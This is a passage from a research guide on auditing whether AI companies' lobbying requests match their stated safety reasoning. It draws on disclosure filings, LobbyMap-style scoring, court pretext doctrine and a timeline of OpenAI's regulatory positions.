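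A lab with "antitrust" in its filing was not necessarily asking for the exemption. It might have opposed an exemption that its rivals wanted, or lobbied about a merger. Microsoft's outside firm listed "antitrust and competition policy" in 2024, well before the argument over a slowdown.

The next step is to compare the entry with the lab's public agenda. If the lab has openly argued for a coordinated slowdown and said that it needs legal protection to take part, the filing is unsurprising. If its published policy proposals never mention antitrust, the researcher should ask what the lab requested and from whom. The omission alone doesn't show that the lab was hiding anything, since companies lobby on many routine matters that they don't write about publicly.

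Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. A lab that thinks development is moving too fast could reasonably want a law that binds everyone and, until Congress passes one, permission to slow down by agreement, so the combination isn't suspicious in itself. The terms of the exemption would be much better evidence of sincerity. A lab with this motive would need permission to agree on limits to training or release, but not on prices. To check this, the researcher needs the text of the request, which is not in the filing.

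### California, New York and Brussels

California is the best place to find out which side a lab took. Companies that employ lobbyists there file quarterly reports of their payments and the bills they lobbied on. Organisations can also register a position with the committee considering a bill, and the committee's published analysis lists supporters and opponents. Some positions are conditional, such as "oppose unless amended" or "support if amended", which was Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in July 2024.

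A conditional position on a bill is more informative than plain support or opposition, because it commits the lab to a view of what is wrong with the bill. The researcher should get the letter stating the position, which normally lists the requested amendments, and check whether the legislature made them. If the lab still opposes the bill after getting everything it asked for, it had some other objection. Moving to neutral after getting half of its amendments is what we would expect from the letter.

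New York's filings list bills and the offices that lobbyists contacted, but not the side they took. The filing dates can still suggest which decision a lab wanted to influence. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, and the governor had yet to decide whether to sign it. Anthropic may therefore have wanted to influence her decision, but the registration doesn't show which outcome it wanted.

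In Brussels, companies that want to meet senior officials generally have to join the EU Transparency Register. Each entry gives the company's yearly lobbying costs as a range, the EU laws it tracks and the associations it belongs to. The European Commission also publishes lists of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, usually with only a few words on the subject of each meeting. The cost figures cover a whole year and are published late, so they are of little use for linking spending to a particular vote. The meeting lists are more useful because they give the names and dates a researcher needs to request documents.

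### Documents that contain the request

Comments to agencies are the easiest of these documents to use. When an agency plans a rule or asks for advice, anyone can reply in writing, and the agency usually publishes the replies. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to exempt companies from some state rules, for instance, was part of its reply to a White House request for ideas on AI policy. A comment states what the lab wants and why, in the lab's own words. However, the lab knows that journalists will read it, so it is better evidence of the lab's official position than of what its lobbyists stress in meetings.

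Freedom-of-information requests can reveal some of what a lab asked for in private. In 2023 Time magazine used them to obtain a white paper in which OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The US law covers federal agencies but not Congress, so it misses much of the lobbying on bills. Agencies may also withhold confidential business information, and replies can take many months.

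Narrow requests tend to work best, and the disclosures help narrow them. For example, Axios reported that Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2026 listed contacts with the Commerce and Treasury departments. A researcher could ask Commerce for its April to June correspondence with Anthropic about export controls, rather than everything it holds on AI.

Leaked drafts, such as the Anthropic draft federal bill that became public in October 2026, have the most exact wording. But the person who leaked a draft had a reason for doing so and may have chosen an old version, so the researcher should ask the lab whether it still stands by the wording before recording a clause as the lab's request.

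Campaign finance reports contain no policy requests. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Some of it went to super PACs, which must name their donors, and some to "dark money" groups, which don't have to, so the published reports understate what any one company gave. Donations may be evidence of motive, but they belong in a separate file from the requests.

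### When a trade association does the asking

A company can also lobby through a trade association, which represents many companies at once. The reason can be ordinary, since small firms can't afford their own lobbyists. But it also lets a company benefit from opposition to a popular bill without opposing the bill in its own name.

In June 2025 the AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, wrote to New York lawmakers that the RAISE Act was unworkable. Suppose a researcher studying Meta finds this letter but no statement on the bill from Meta itself. Recording "Meta opposed the RAISE Act" would go too far, since the Alliance has many members, including universities, and they are unlikely to have all agreed on a state bill. Leaving the letter out would also be a mistake, because companies could then keep their opposition off the record by never signing anything themselves.

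When a letter comes from an association the lab belongs to, the researcher should record the association as the speaker and note the lab's membership beside it. The letter counts as the lab's own position only if something besides membership connects the lab to it, such as a signature, a public endorsement, or evidence that the lab's staff helped write it. The researcher should also ask the lab whether it agrees with the letter and record the answer, even if it is "no comment".

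Membership in an association can mean very little, since a company may pay dues without having any say in the association's positions. A board seat is stronger evidence, especially if the association needs the board's approval to oppose a bill.

The researcher should list every association a lab belongs to before reading what the associations wrote, to avoid picking only the letters that suit a theory. Some labs will turn out to belong to groups on opposite sides of the same bill. The researcher should also check which version of the bill each letter addressed. New York's governor secured changes before signing the RAISE Act, so a letter opposing it in June 2025 was about a stricter bill than the one that became law. That letter doesn't show that the association opposed the final text, still less that its members did.

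### One row of the record

Each row should hold one request. A letter that asks for four amendments needs four rows, because the lab's safety argument might support only three of them. If a source doesn't give a detail, the researcher should write "not disclosed" rather than infer it from what the company would probably want, because the guess would later look like evidence.

The table below shows the template filled in for OpenAI's letter to California and for the filing on Microsoft's behalf. The second row can't test any prediction yet, but it shows what to look for next.

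| Field | What to enter | OpenAI's letter | Microsoft's filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Day of the request, or the period if that is all there is | 12 August 2025 | October to December 2024 |
| Speaker | Who made the request, and for whom | OpenAI, in its own name | West Front Strategies, for Microsoft |
| Audience | Who received it, and whether it was public | Governor of California; public | Federal officials; conversations private |
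| Bill | Number and version | None named; SB 53 was before the legislature | None named in the entry on AI |
| Exact request | A quotation if possible, otherwise a paraphrase marked as one | Paraphrase: avoid rules that duplicate or contradict those of other democracies | Not disclosed |
| Reason given | The speaker's reason, not the researcher's | Paraphrase: OpenAI already accepts European and federal commitments | None |
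| Source | Document, location and a saved copy | The published letter | LD-2 report, described by cainhillier |

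## Scoring the record against public positions

A careful record of a lab's requests can run to hundreds of rows, so anyone can pick out a few that make the lab look good or bad. Scoring every row by the same rule makes it harder to cherry-pick. The most developed scoring system comes from climate policy. InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, launched LobbyMap in 2015 to score companies on whether they support or obstruct climate policy. LobbyMap now covers more than 1,000 companies and about 330 industry associations. It uses only public evidence, so it doesn't need the companies' cooperation.

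### How LobbyMap works

LobbyMap sorts evidence into a grid. Each of its 13 rows is a topic, such as carbon taxes, and each of its seven columns is a kind of source, such as the company's website, its chief executive's statements or its submissions to governments. An analyst puts each piece of evidence in the cell where its topic and source meet, quotes the relevant passage and scores it from -2 to +2. For evidence about a specific government proposal, the scores have these meanings:

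| Score | The company's position |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strongly supports the proposal, or wants to make it stronger |
| +1 | Supports it in general terms |
| 0 | Unclear |
| -1 | Doesn't support it, or supports it on conditions that would weaken it |
| -2 | Opposes it |

The definition of -1 is especially worth copying because companies may be reluctant to oppose a popular bill outright. Under this rule, "we support the bill, provided that..." gets a negative score if the condition would weaken the bill.

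Analysts also rate each item's importance from 0 to 10, so that a detailed proposal counts for more than a passing remark. The software combines the items in each cell, giving recent ones more weight and excluding anything over five years old. It then takes a weighted average of the cells. Among the sources, submissions to governments and statements by senior managers carry the most weight. Specific policies carry more weight than general topics, such as the need for climate regulation. Weights also vary by industry, so emissions standards count for more for carmakers.

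The resulting Organization Score runs from 0 (full opposition) to 100 (full support). InfluenceMap interprets a score above 75 as broad support for policies that would meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. It calls scores from 50 to 75 mixed and treats scores below 50 as misalignment, which is more serious the lower the score.

The formula for converting points to a percentage can change the verdict. In what appears to be an older description of its method, InfluenceMap divided a company's points by the most it could have earned. The company in the example earned 71 points out of a possible 186 across 93 applicable cells, which gave it 38%. Under that formula, a company with no clear position on anything would get 0, and a determined opponent would get a negative score. Today 0 means full opposition, and the simplest formula for that scale is (mean points per cell + 2) / 4 × 100,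 which gives the same company 69%. A score of 38% would fall in today's "misaligned" range and 69% in the "mixed" range, so anyone who publishes scores should print the formula next to them.

Missing evidence is a harder problem. When analysts find nothing for a cell, the software divides that cell's weight among the others in the same row, according to InfluenceMap's FAQ. This is fair to a company with no stake in a policy. But suppose a company praises a carbon tax on its website and argues against it in private meetings. The cell for submissions is empty, so its weight passes to the website and other public sources, and the company scores better than it would if analysts knew about the meetings. Lobbying disclosures might reveal such meetings, but InfluenceMap lists them only as a source it may add.

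Companies also lobby through trade associations. LobbyMap scores each association as it would a company, and then calculates a Relationship Score for each member. Analysts rate the strength of the membership from 1 to 10 and the association's power from 0 to 10. A seat on the board strengthens the relationship, and public disagreement with the association weakens it. In the older description's example, a company's six associations give it a Relationship Score of 48%, and this formula reproduces that figure:

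Relationship Score = sum of (association's score × strength × power) / sum of (strength × power)

Suppose a lab sits on the board of an association that scores 20 (strength 8) and is an ordinary member of an equally powerful one that scores 80 (strength 3). Its Relationship Score would be about 36, compared with a simple average of 50. InfluenceMap then combines this score with the Organization Score into a grade from A+ to F for each company. Someone checking a lab's consistency should skip that step, because it treats association letters the lab may never have seen as part of the lab's own position.

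InfluenceMap's Engagement Intensity score measures how much a company lobbies, regardless of which side it takes. A score above 12 indicates active lobbying, and one above 25 indicates highly active or strategic lobbying. InfluenceMap gives no Organization Score to companies below 5 because there is too little evidence. Trackers of AI labs need a similar minimum so that they don't rank a lab scored on two letters alongside one scored on two hundred.

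### Whether a company describes its own lobbying accurately

In a separate assessment, InfluenceMap (2024) compares what a company has published about its lobbying with what LobbyMap's analysts found. The assessment is for Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large polluters to cut emissions.

- A company gets green if its account of its positions and activities on specific policies is accurate, or omits only one item of material evidence.
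- It gets amber if the account omits more than one such item.
- It gets red if there is no account, or only general statements such as support for the Paris Agreement.

"Material" means consistent or strategic lobbying on a specific policy. Several minor instances can qualify, and so can a single important one, such as a direct approach to policymakers. A similar test covers the company's account of its trade associations, but only associations with an Engagement Intensity of at least 12. Accounts more than two years old don't count. InfluenceMap applies these checks to more than 150 companies and is extending them to every company on LobbyMap, according to its *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*. InfluenceMap separately grades how companies review and correct their lobbying, partly against the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, an investor standard.

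The accuracy check is the easiest part of the system to apply to AI labs, because it doesn't require a view about which policies are good. A lab that openly fights every safety bill could be rated green. A researcher could compare the positions on a lab's policy page with the lobbying record and list what the page leaves out.

Allowing one omission would be too generous for this purpose, though, because a lab could disclose twenty routine letters and leave out the one asking a governor for a veto. Describing each omission would be better than counting them.

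### Choosing a benchmark for AI

LobbyMap's analysts score a company's position against an outside standard, called the benchmark position. For general questions, InfluenceMap takes its benchmarks from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a body of 195 governments that reviews climate research. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions analysed more than 1,500 scenarios. InfluenceMap looks for findings that hold across many of the scenarios that meet the Paris goals, and prefers findings in which the IPCC has the most confidence.

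This works because governments have agreed on a target for warming, and a recognised body can estimate which policies would meet it. AI policy has neither. Tran and colleagues say one difficulty of regulating AI is the lack of a single body that could form an expert consensus. They cite a 2025 proposal by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, should take on this role. Even if it did, its experts would struggle to estimate how much a licensing rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe, whereas climate scientists can estimate how much a given cut in emissions would reduce warming.

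There are at least three possible substitutes.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own safety reasoning | The lab asks for what its argument requires | A modest or vague argument is easy to satisfy |
| An expert report | The lab agrees with those experts | The choice of experts may decide the result |
| A named bill | The lab supports that bill | A lab can have good reasons to oppose a bill |

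The right benchmark for a lab's advocacy is the lab's own reasoning, which the researcher can apply by turning the earlier table of predictions into a scale. A request gets +2 if the lab's argument requires it, +1 if it fits the argument well, 0 if the argument has no bearing on it, -1 if it fits badly and -2 if the argument rules it out. The drawback is that this holds the labs that give the strongest warnings to the highest standard. A lab that has never mentioned catastrophic risk could oppose every bill on the subject without getting a negative score, so researchers shouldn't use these scores to rank labs.

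An expert report is better suited to judging whether the lab's position is a good one. The researcher should choose a report that predates the dispute, takes a position on the policy in question and wasn't funded by the lab. Scoring the lab against two reports that reach different conclusions would be even better, because it would show how much the score depends on the choice of report.

Bills are the most concrete benchmark. One of InfluenceMap's rules for using government proposals is that the proposal must still be close to its original intent, and not the product of heavy corporate lobbying. California's SB 1047 shows why. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic raised concerns about the bill in 2024 and influenced changes that softened it, after which Dario Amodei wrote in a letter that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". That letter might get +1 when scored against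 the final text, while Anthropic's requests to soften the bill would get -1 against the original. If the researcher used only the final version, a company could improve its score by weakening a bill and then praising the result.

InfluenceMap also refuses to use proposals from governments that have rejected the Paris Agreement, citing the US Environmental Protection Agency in November 2019 as an example. AI policy has no equivalent agreement for ruling out a government's proposal. If a researcher used the White House's call for "minimally burdensome" national rules as the benchmark, a lab that defended stricter state laws would look obstructive. The researcher has to publicly justify the choice of bill, and should score the lab against the bill separately from scoring it against its own reasoning.

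### A simplified example

This invented example ignores the weights for importance, age and source. A lab argues that AI models are becoming dangerous enough that outsiders should test them before release. In public, its chief executive calls for mandatory outside testing in an essay (+2) and a speech (+2), and the lab supports testing in general terms on its blog (+1). In its submissions to government, the lab asks a committee to let companies choose which tests to run (-1) and tells an agency that testing should stay voluntary (-2).

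The public statements have a mean of 1.67, which converts to about 92 out of 100 ((1.67 + 2) / 4 × 100). The submissions have a mean of -1.5, which converts to 12.5, so the gap is about 79 points. Averaging all five items together would give the lab a 60, which looks like lukewarm support and hides the difference. LobbyMap's grid allows this comparison between sources, but its headline score averages across them.

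This gap would be good evidence that the lab asked officials for less than it called for in public, but it wouldn't show why. The lab may have changed its mind between the speech and the submissions, or may think the particular tests in the bill are useless. The dates and the reasons given in the letters can help to settle this. The public statements and the submissions also have to be about the same policy. A speech about testing, for example, wouldn't conflict with a submission about copyright.

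Some of the gap may come from the difference between kinds of document. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied organisations that had both written to the European Commission about its planned AI rules and filled in a survey on the same subject. They scored the concern about AI expressed in each source on a common scale. On average, business associations expressed about one standard deviation more concern in their submissions than in the survey, while public authorities expressed 0.7 less. The researchers warn against treating these differences as proof of strategy, since the conventions of each kind of document could also produce them. Scoring several labs on the same policy would therefore help. If they all have a gap of about 79 points, that gap is weak evidence about any one of them.

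The size of the gap also depends on which items the researcher found and how they divided them up.

| Change to the example | Public | Submissions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 12.5 | 79 |
| Leave out one public statement scored +2 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 75 |
| Leave out the submission scored -2 | 92 | 25 | 67 |
| Leave out the submission scored -1 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| Add a submission scored +2 | 92 | 42 | 50 |
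| Split the -2 submission into four requests, each scored -2 | 92 | 5 | 87 |

In every row, the lab's advocacy asks for less than its public positions do, so that finding is fairly robust. The figure of 79 is not robust, so the researcher should report the range from 50 to 92 instead.

The researcher should also work out how much missing evidence would change the conclusion. Two more submissions scored +2 would cut the gap to 35, so the researcher should ask the lab whether it has sent any supportive letters that aren't public. Closing the gap would take 19 such submissions, and it's hard to believe that a lab would have kept that many helpful letters private.

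### The existing AI trackers

Nobody has built a LobbyMap for AI, but a few trackers cover part of what it does. The Future of Life Institute's lobbying indicator, from July 2025, describes seven companies' positions on the EU AI Act, state regulation and preemption. It is a useful starting point because it often gives a company's reasons as well as its position. However, it was published before California's SB 53 became law and before OpenAI's requests changed in 2026.

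The indicator also describes similar evidence differently for Google DeepMind and Meta. Two trade groups with links to both Google and Meta, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed New York's RAISE Act. Google's column lists opposition by groups "with ties to" Google DeepMind, while Meta's column lists opposition by Meta itself, through affiliated groups. Meta's links were somewhat closer, since it co-founded Tech:NYC and belongs to the AI Alliance, which wrote its own letter. But neither fact makes Meta the author of the letters, and a researcher who copied both entries would record a difference between the companies that comes mostly from the wording.

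The indicator's citations also need checking. Eight of its links contain a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT, so someone probably found those articles through the chatbot. The claims may still be right, but chatbots sometimes cite a real article for a claim it doesn't support. For example, the indicator cites a 2025 Politico article for Meta's lobbying on the AI Act in 2022 and 2023, although the article's web address refers to Google's criticism of EU rules. The article may also discuss Meta, but a researcher should read it before relying on the claim. Two other citations, to Semafor and to a document about OpenAI's position on SB 1047, appear to have no link.

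AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks labs' safety practices, is closer to the record a researcher needs. It lists companies' positions on individual bills and links to primary sources. It counts Anthropic as neutral on the final version of SB 1047, whereas the Future of Life Institute calls Amodei's letter "cautious support". Both readings are reasonable, since Amodei thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but said the company wasn't certain. The letter could get 0 or +1 on LobbyMap's scale, and in a group of three items that choice would change the score by about 8 points. Two people should therefore score each item separately and publish their disagreements.

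ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects pairs of statements under the headings "What They Say" and "What They Do". One of its best pairs contrasts Anthropic's view that governments should create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying against testing and auditing in California. Both statements are about the same policy, so the pair could reveal a real inconsistency. But it attributes the California proposal to "California regulators", and if this means SB 1047, a state senator proposed it. A researcher would still need to find out which provisions Anthropic objected to and why.

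Only four of the eight different pairs on Anthropic and OpenAI concern lobbying. The others concern a broken promise about advancing AI capabilities, OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company, and changes in how Sam Altman, its chief executive, talks about risk. These criticisms may be fair, but they don't test whether a lab's policy requests follow from its safety argument.

ControlAI set out to collect inconsistencies, so its list can't show how common they are. A company that kept its word 99 times out of 100 could still fill a page like this over a few years. The pairs are best used as leads. The researcher can trace each one to its sources and record it alongside the cases where the lab was consistent.

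### Letting language models do the scoring

InfluenceMap's analysts assess more than 30,000 pieces of evidence a year, far more than a journalist or a small research group could manage. Language models could do much of this reading, and LobbyMap has been one of the main tests of whether they can do it well.

*An NLP Benchmark Dataset for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (Morio and Manning, 2023) turns LobbyMap's evidence into a test with more than 10,000 documents. A model reads a document, such as a company's sustainability report, and has to identify the climate policies it discusses, the company's position on each and the pages that contain the evidence. Morio and Manning trained their models on documents from before 2022 and tested them on later ones, much as an analyst would use them. The models had an F-score of about 70% for finding the right pages, a measure that falls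 both when a model misses relevant pages and when it picks irrelevant ones.

Getting everything right was harder, with results on the dataset ranging from 31% to 57.3% in *Detecting Greenwashing*, a survey by Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025). Part of that range may be due to differences in scoring. *NLP for Social Good* (2025) lists a strict score, a score based on overlapping pages and a score for whole documents.

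These figures are a poor guide to what models can do now, because the early tests used much smaller models, such as BERT and Longformer. *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) describes a newer system that searches documents for relevant passages, then has one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models give a score and a reason. An analyst can compare the reason with the passage, which makes mistakes easier to spot. But the developers tested the system on a proprietary dataset built with InfluenceMap, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

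A better model won't help if the researcher asks it the wrong question. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had a Qwen3.5 model score 348 submissions on AI regulation five times each. Its scores correlated above 0.99 from one run to the next, but their correlation with the same organisations' survey answers was only 0.03 for concern about safety, 0.18 for concern about rights, and 0.10 for the importance of explaining AI decisions.

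This may be partly because the model and the survey measured different things. The researchers asked the model whether the text discussed safety risks, while the survey question was about how concerned the organisation was. Almost any submission on AI regulation mentions safety, even if the organisation isn't very worried about it. The survey isn't a perfect measure of concern either. But the result shows that a model's scores can be almost perfectly consistent with each other while measuring something other than what the researcher wanted to measure.

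Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI labs. If they asked a model how strongly a letter supports AI safety, a letter with three pages on catastrophic risk followed by a request for an exemption would probably score well. It would be better to give the model the letter and the bill's text, and ask what change the lab requests and whether that change would make the bill stronger or weaker. The model should quote the sentence it relied on.

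Someone who knows the bill should score a sample by hand without seeing the model's answers. Even then, the person and the model may disagree because the documents are ambiguous. For *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023), two researchers sorted 200 documents from lobby groups by whether they stated a policy position. Their agreement was only 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. About 95% of the documents picked out by the program they then built did state a position, but the program found only 39% of all the documents that did. A researcher using a program like that to build a lobbying record would miss most of the requests.

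Larger datasets don't necessarily help, either. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) combines companies' public stances, as classified by a language model, with the lobbying spending of 651 firms. This could show whether outspoken companies also lobby more, but not whether they lobby for the positions they state publicly, because spending totals don't show which side a company took.

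### What citation counts can and can't show

Language models can also extract the evidence that companies cite, which may seem a more objective way to test their reasons. Tran and colleagues did this for comments on US federal AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 requests for comment from 10 agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns, and files without usable text.

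The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find each citation and the sentence it supported. To check its accuracy, they labelled 101 documents by hand. The model's F-score was 86% for the sentences and 81% for both links and footnotes. It was weaker at identifying which organisation an author belonged to, at 70%, although the researchers took most affiliations from official records. For sources that simple rules couldn't classify, they used Claude Opus 5 and kept only its high-confidence answers, which were about half. Of the 623 they checked, 620 were correct. So models can do this work well if people handle the low-confidence cases.

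The table shows how many citations each group made for every one that a business made in a comment of the same length.

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

The groups also cited different kinds of sources. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited 83% fewer research articles than websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms and their associations divide the work, with firms relying on informal sources and associations presenting regulators with legal and government ones. This is another reason to include association letters in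 the record.

Businesses cited their own research less often than universities did. About 16% of the research businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The 64% figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and the researchers present it as a pattern for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI research, and made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited. A high share of preprints is therefore a reason to read the papers carefully, but not evidence of bad faith.

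None of these counts show whether a lab's position depends on a given reason. Suppose a lab asks Congress to license open-weight models and cites its own preprint showing that users can remove the models' safeguards. The lab may have made the request because of that finding, or it may have wanted to restrict open-weight competitors and asked its researchers for something to cite. The comment would contain the same citation in both cases. A lab's position could also depend on a reason it doesn't cite, for example if it was acting on test results too dangerous to publish. Tran and colleagues didn't examine how commenters used their citations, so their data can't separate these cases.

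A researcher can still use citations to decide what to watch. Of the 921 different preprints in the study, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Others may turn out to be wrong. If the preprint behind a lab's request is one of them, the researcher can check whether the lab changes the request or just cites another paper.

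## Comparing the reasons given to different audiences and at different times

Each row of the lobbying record already gives the date, the audience and the lab's stated reason. Those details make two further comparisons possible.

A reviewer can compare what a lab told the public, legislators, regulators and investors about one policy in the same month, since a lab can change its mind in a year. A lab will normally emphasize different points to different audiences, but it shouldn't contradict itself about facts. If it tells senators that its next model could help someone build a weapon, and tells investors that the same model poses no serious risk, it has told at least one of those audiences something it doesn't believe.

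A timeline comparison tracks one position over several years to check whether the lab had its stated reasons before it took the position, and whether those reasons changed while the position stayed the same.

### How courts test a stated reason

Judges have dealt with this problem for decades, because employers who discriminate rarely admit it. The usual method comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom the company had laid off, took part in a protest that blocked traffic near its plant. The company later advertised for mechanics and turned him down. The Court set out three steps for such cases:

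1. The employee shows facts that would suggest discrimination if nobody explained them. Green belonged to a racial minority and was qualified, and the company rejected him and kept looking.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason. McDonnell Douglas cited the illegal protest.
3. The employee gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, or cover for the real one. Evidence that the company had kept white workers who did something equally serious would have helped Green.

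At the second step, the employer only has to offer evidence of a reason, which the U.S. Supreme Court called a burden of production in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Oyez, a website about the Court, overstates this burden by describing it as a duty to "prove" the reason.

*Hicks* also illustrates a limit on what a researcher can conclude from finding that a lab's stated reason isn't its real one. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house, lost his job. The trial judge didn't believe the employer's reasons, but thought Hicks's bosses might have disliked him personally. The Supreme Court held that disbelieving the employer allowed the judge to find discrimination but didn't require him to. Similarly, showing that a lab's support for a law isn't motivated by safety doesn't show that the lab wants to block competitors, because it might be worried about bad headlines instead.

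Courts also consider whether the employer's story changes. If a manager blames budget cuts when she fires someone but at trial says it was for lateness, a jury may infer that neither was the reason. But a manager who first says "poor performance" and later lists three missed deadlines has added detail without changing her story.

For labs, the researcher can start with a mismatch, such as a policy request that helps the lab but doesn't follow from its safety argument. The researcher then asks the lab to explain the mismatch and checks whether the other things the explanation implies are true. ControlAI pairs OpenAI's professed support for regulation with its lobbying to reduce EU rules, but leaves out the explanation OpenAI had given.

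### The census case

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Several states and campaign groups sued.

According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the documents showed that Ross and his staff had begun exploring the question soon after he took office in 2017. They tried to get other agencies to ask for the data, and eventually persuaded the Justice Department to do it. Ross's account also changed. In a second memo, filed after the lawsuits began, he acknowledged that he had been considering the question since early 2017. The Court voted five to four to send the decision back to his department. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the only reason Ross had given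 "seems to have been contrived", according to Courthouse News.

The Court did not hold that a reason is fake whenever the decision came first. It accepted that officials often have unstated reasons, including political ones, and held that judges can't reject a stated reason just because others may exist. It also found that the evidence before Ross supported his choice. But it counted against him that his department "went to great lengths to elicit the request" (quoted by the law firm Steptoe) and that he offered no other reason.

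For a lab, the equivalent would be an email in which a lobbyist asks the lab's researchers for a study to support a decision the lab has already made. Such an email would be far stronger evidence than the order of events alone.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

Judges can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions. In the census case, the trial judge ordered the government to complete its record and, as the Federalist Society notes, authorised depositions of senior officials. The Supreme Court put Ross's own deposition on hold, but the documents were revealing enough without it. A journalist has only what the lab publishes, governments release and people leak, so failing to find an earlier decision is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

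A lab's silence about its reasons is also weaker evidence than an employer's or a federal agency's. An employer that gives no reason at the second step can lose the case, and a federal agency must disclose the basis for its actions. A lab can decline to comment without breaking any rule, and it can legally lobby for its own profit.

Statements to investors are a partial exception, because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That matches what the company tells the public. But lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so a risk that a lab stressed to legislators but left out of its filing would be more informative than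 one that appears in both.

### OpenAI's reasons from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI is a useful example because its requests have changed so much. The first row of the table comes from documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission and described in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The two rows on Sam Altman's testimony draw on SiliconANGLE (2023), *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025), and GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. The August 2026 row comes from *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the other rows come from OpenAI's own documents.

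| Date | Audience | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | EU officials | Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI's own safeguards are "industry-leading" |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate | License or register the most capable models | Regulation is "critical to mitigate the risks" |
| 21 August 2024 | California senator | Oppose SB 1047 | National security is a federal matter; a "patchwork" of state laws; China; engineers would leave |
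| 8 May 2025 | US Senate | Don't require government approval before release | It would be "disastrous" for the US lead |
| 11 August 2025 | Governor of California | Accept federal or EU commitments as compliance with state rules | Duplication; China; burdens on small developers |
| 15 July 2026 | Public | States should copy one another and leave technical reviews to federal experts | "Policy creep"; federal expertise |
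| 21 August 2026 | Public | Toughen SB 53 | To "raise the safety and security bar" |
| 9 September 2026 | Public and Congress | Mandatory national rules; support for four California bills | A "recent jump in capabilities" |

From 2023 onwards, OpenAI wanted the federal government to take the lead, and in 2025 it wrote that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines. That is a fair description of who it thought should make the rules, but it hides a large change in how strict OpenAI wanted them to be.

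### Comparing audiences within a month

In an August 2025 letter to the governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote of matching "emerging global standards" and began with the EU's code of practice. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) put national standards first and credited the global ones to American leadership. The request was the same in both, so the difference looks like ordinary tailoring of emphasis to the audience.

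The comparison is harder for September 2026, although OpenAI was talking about regulation constantly. The statements to the public and to legislators come from Lehane's essay *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), and Altman's remarks on government testing come from Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had submitted a draft share-sale filing in June, but confidentially.

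| Audience | What OpenAI said in September 2026 | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public | AI is moving quickly and "policy needs to move with it" | Few, since Lehane signed and dated it |
| Legislators | Congress should pass mandatory rules before it adjourns | From the same essay; private letters may differ |
| Regulators | Working closely with government safety institutes "will become more important" | Altman told a reporter, not a regulator |
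| Investors | Not disclosed | The filing was confidential |

The entries don't conflict, but this is weak evidence of consistency because all the entries we can fill in come from OpenAI's public statements. The White House also doesn't plan to publish its framework for testing models, so outsiders can't see much of what companies and officials discuss. A researcher should record this comparison as incomplete rather than passed.

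The contrast was sharper in May 2023, when Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for powerful AI models and told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave. Perhaps he liked regulation only while it was hypothetical, or perhaps he thought it was sensible to license a few powerful models but not to regulate a much wider range of products, as the EU planned to. To tell which explanation is right, we need to work out what each one predicts.

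### Innocent explanations and what they predict

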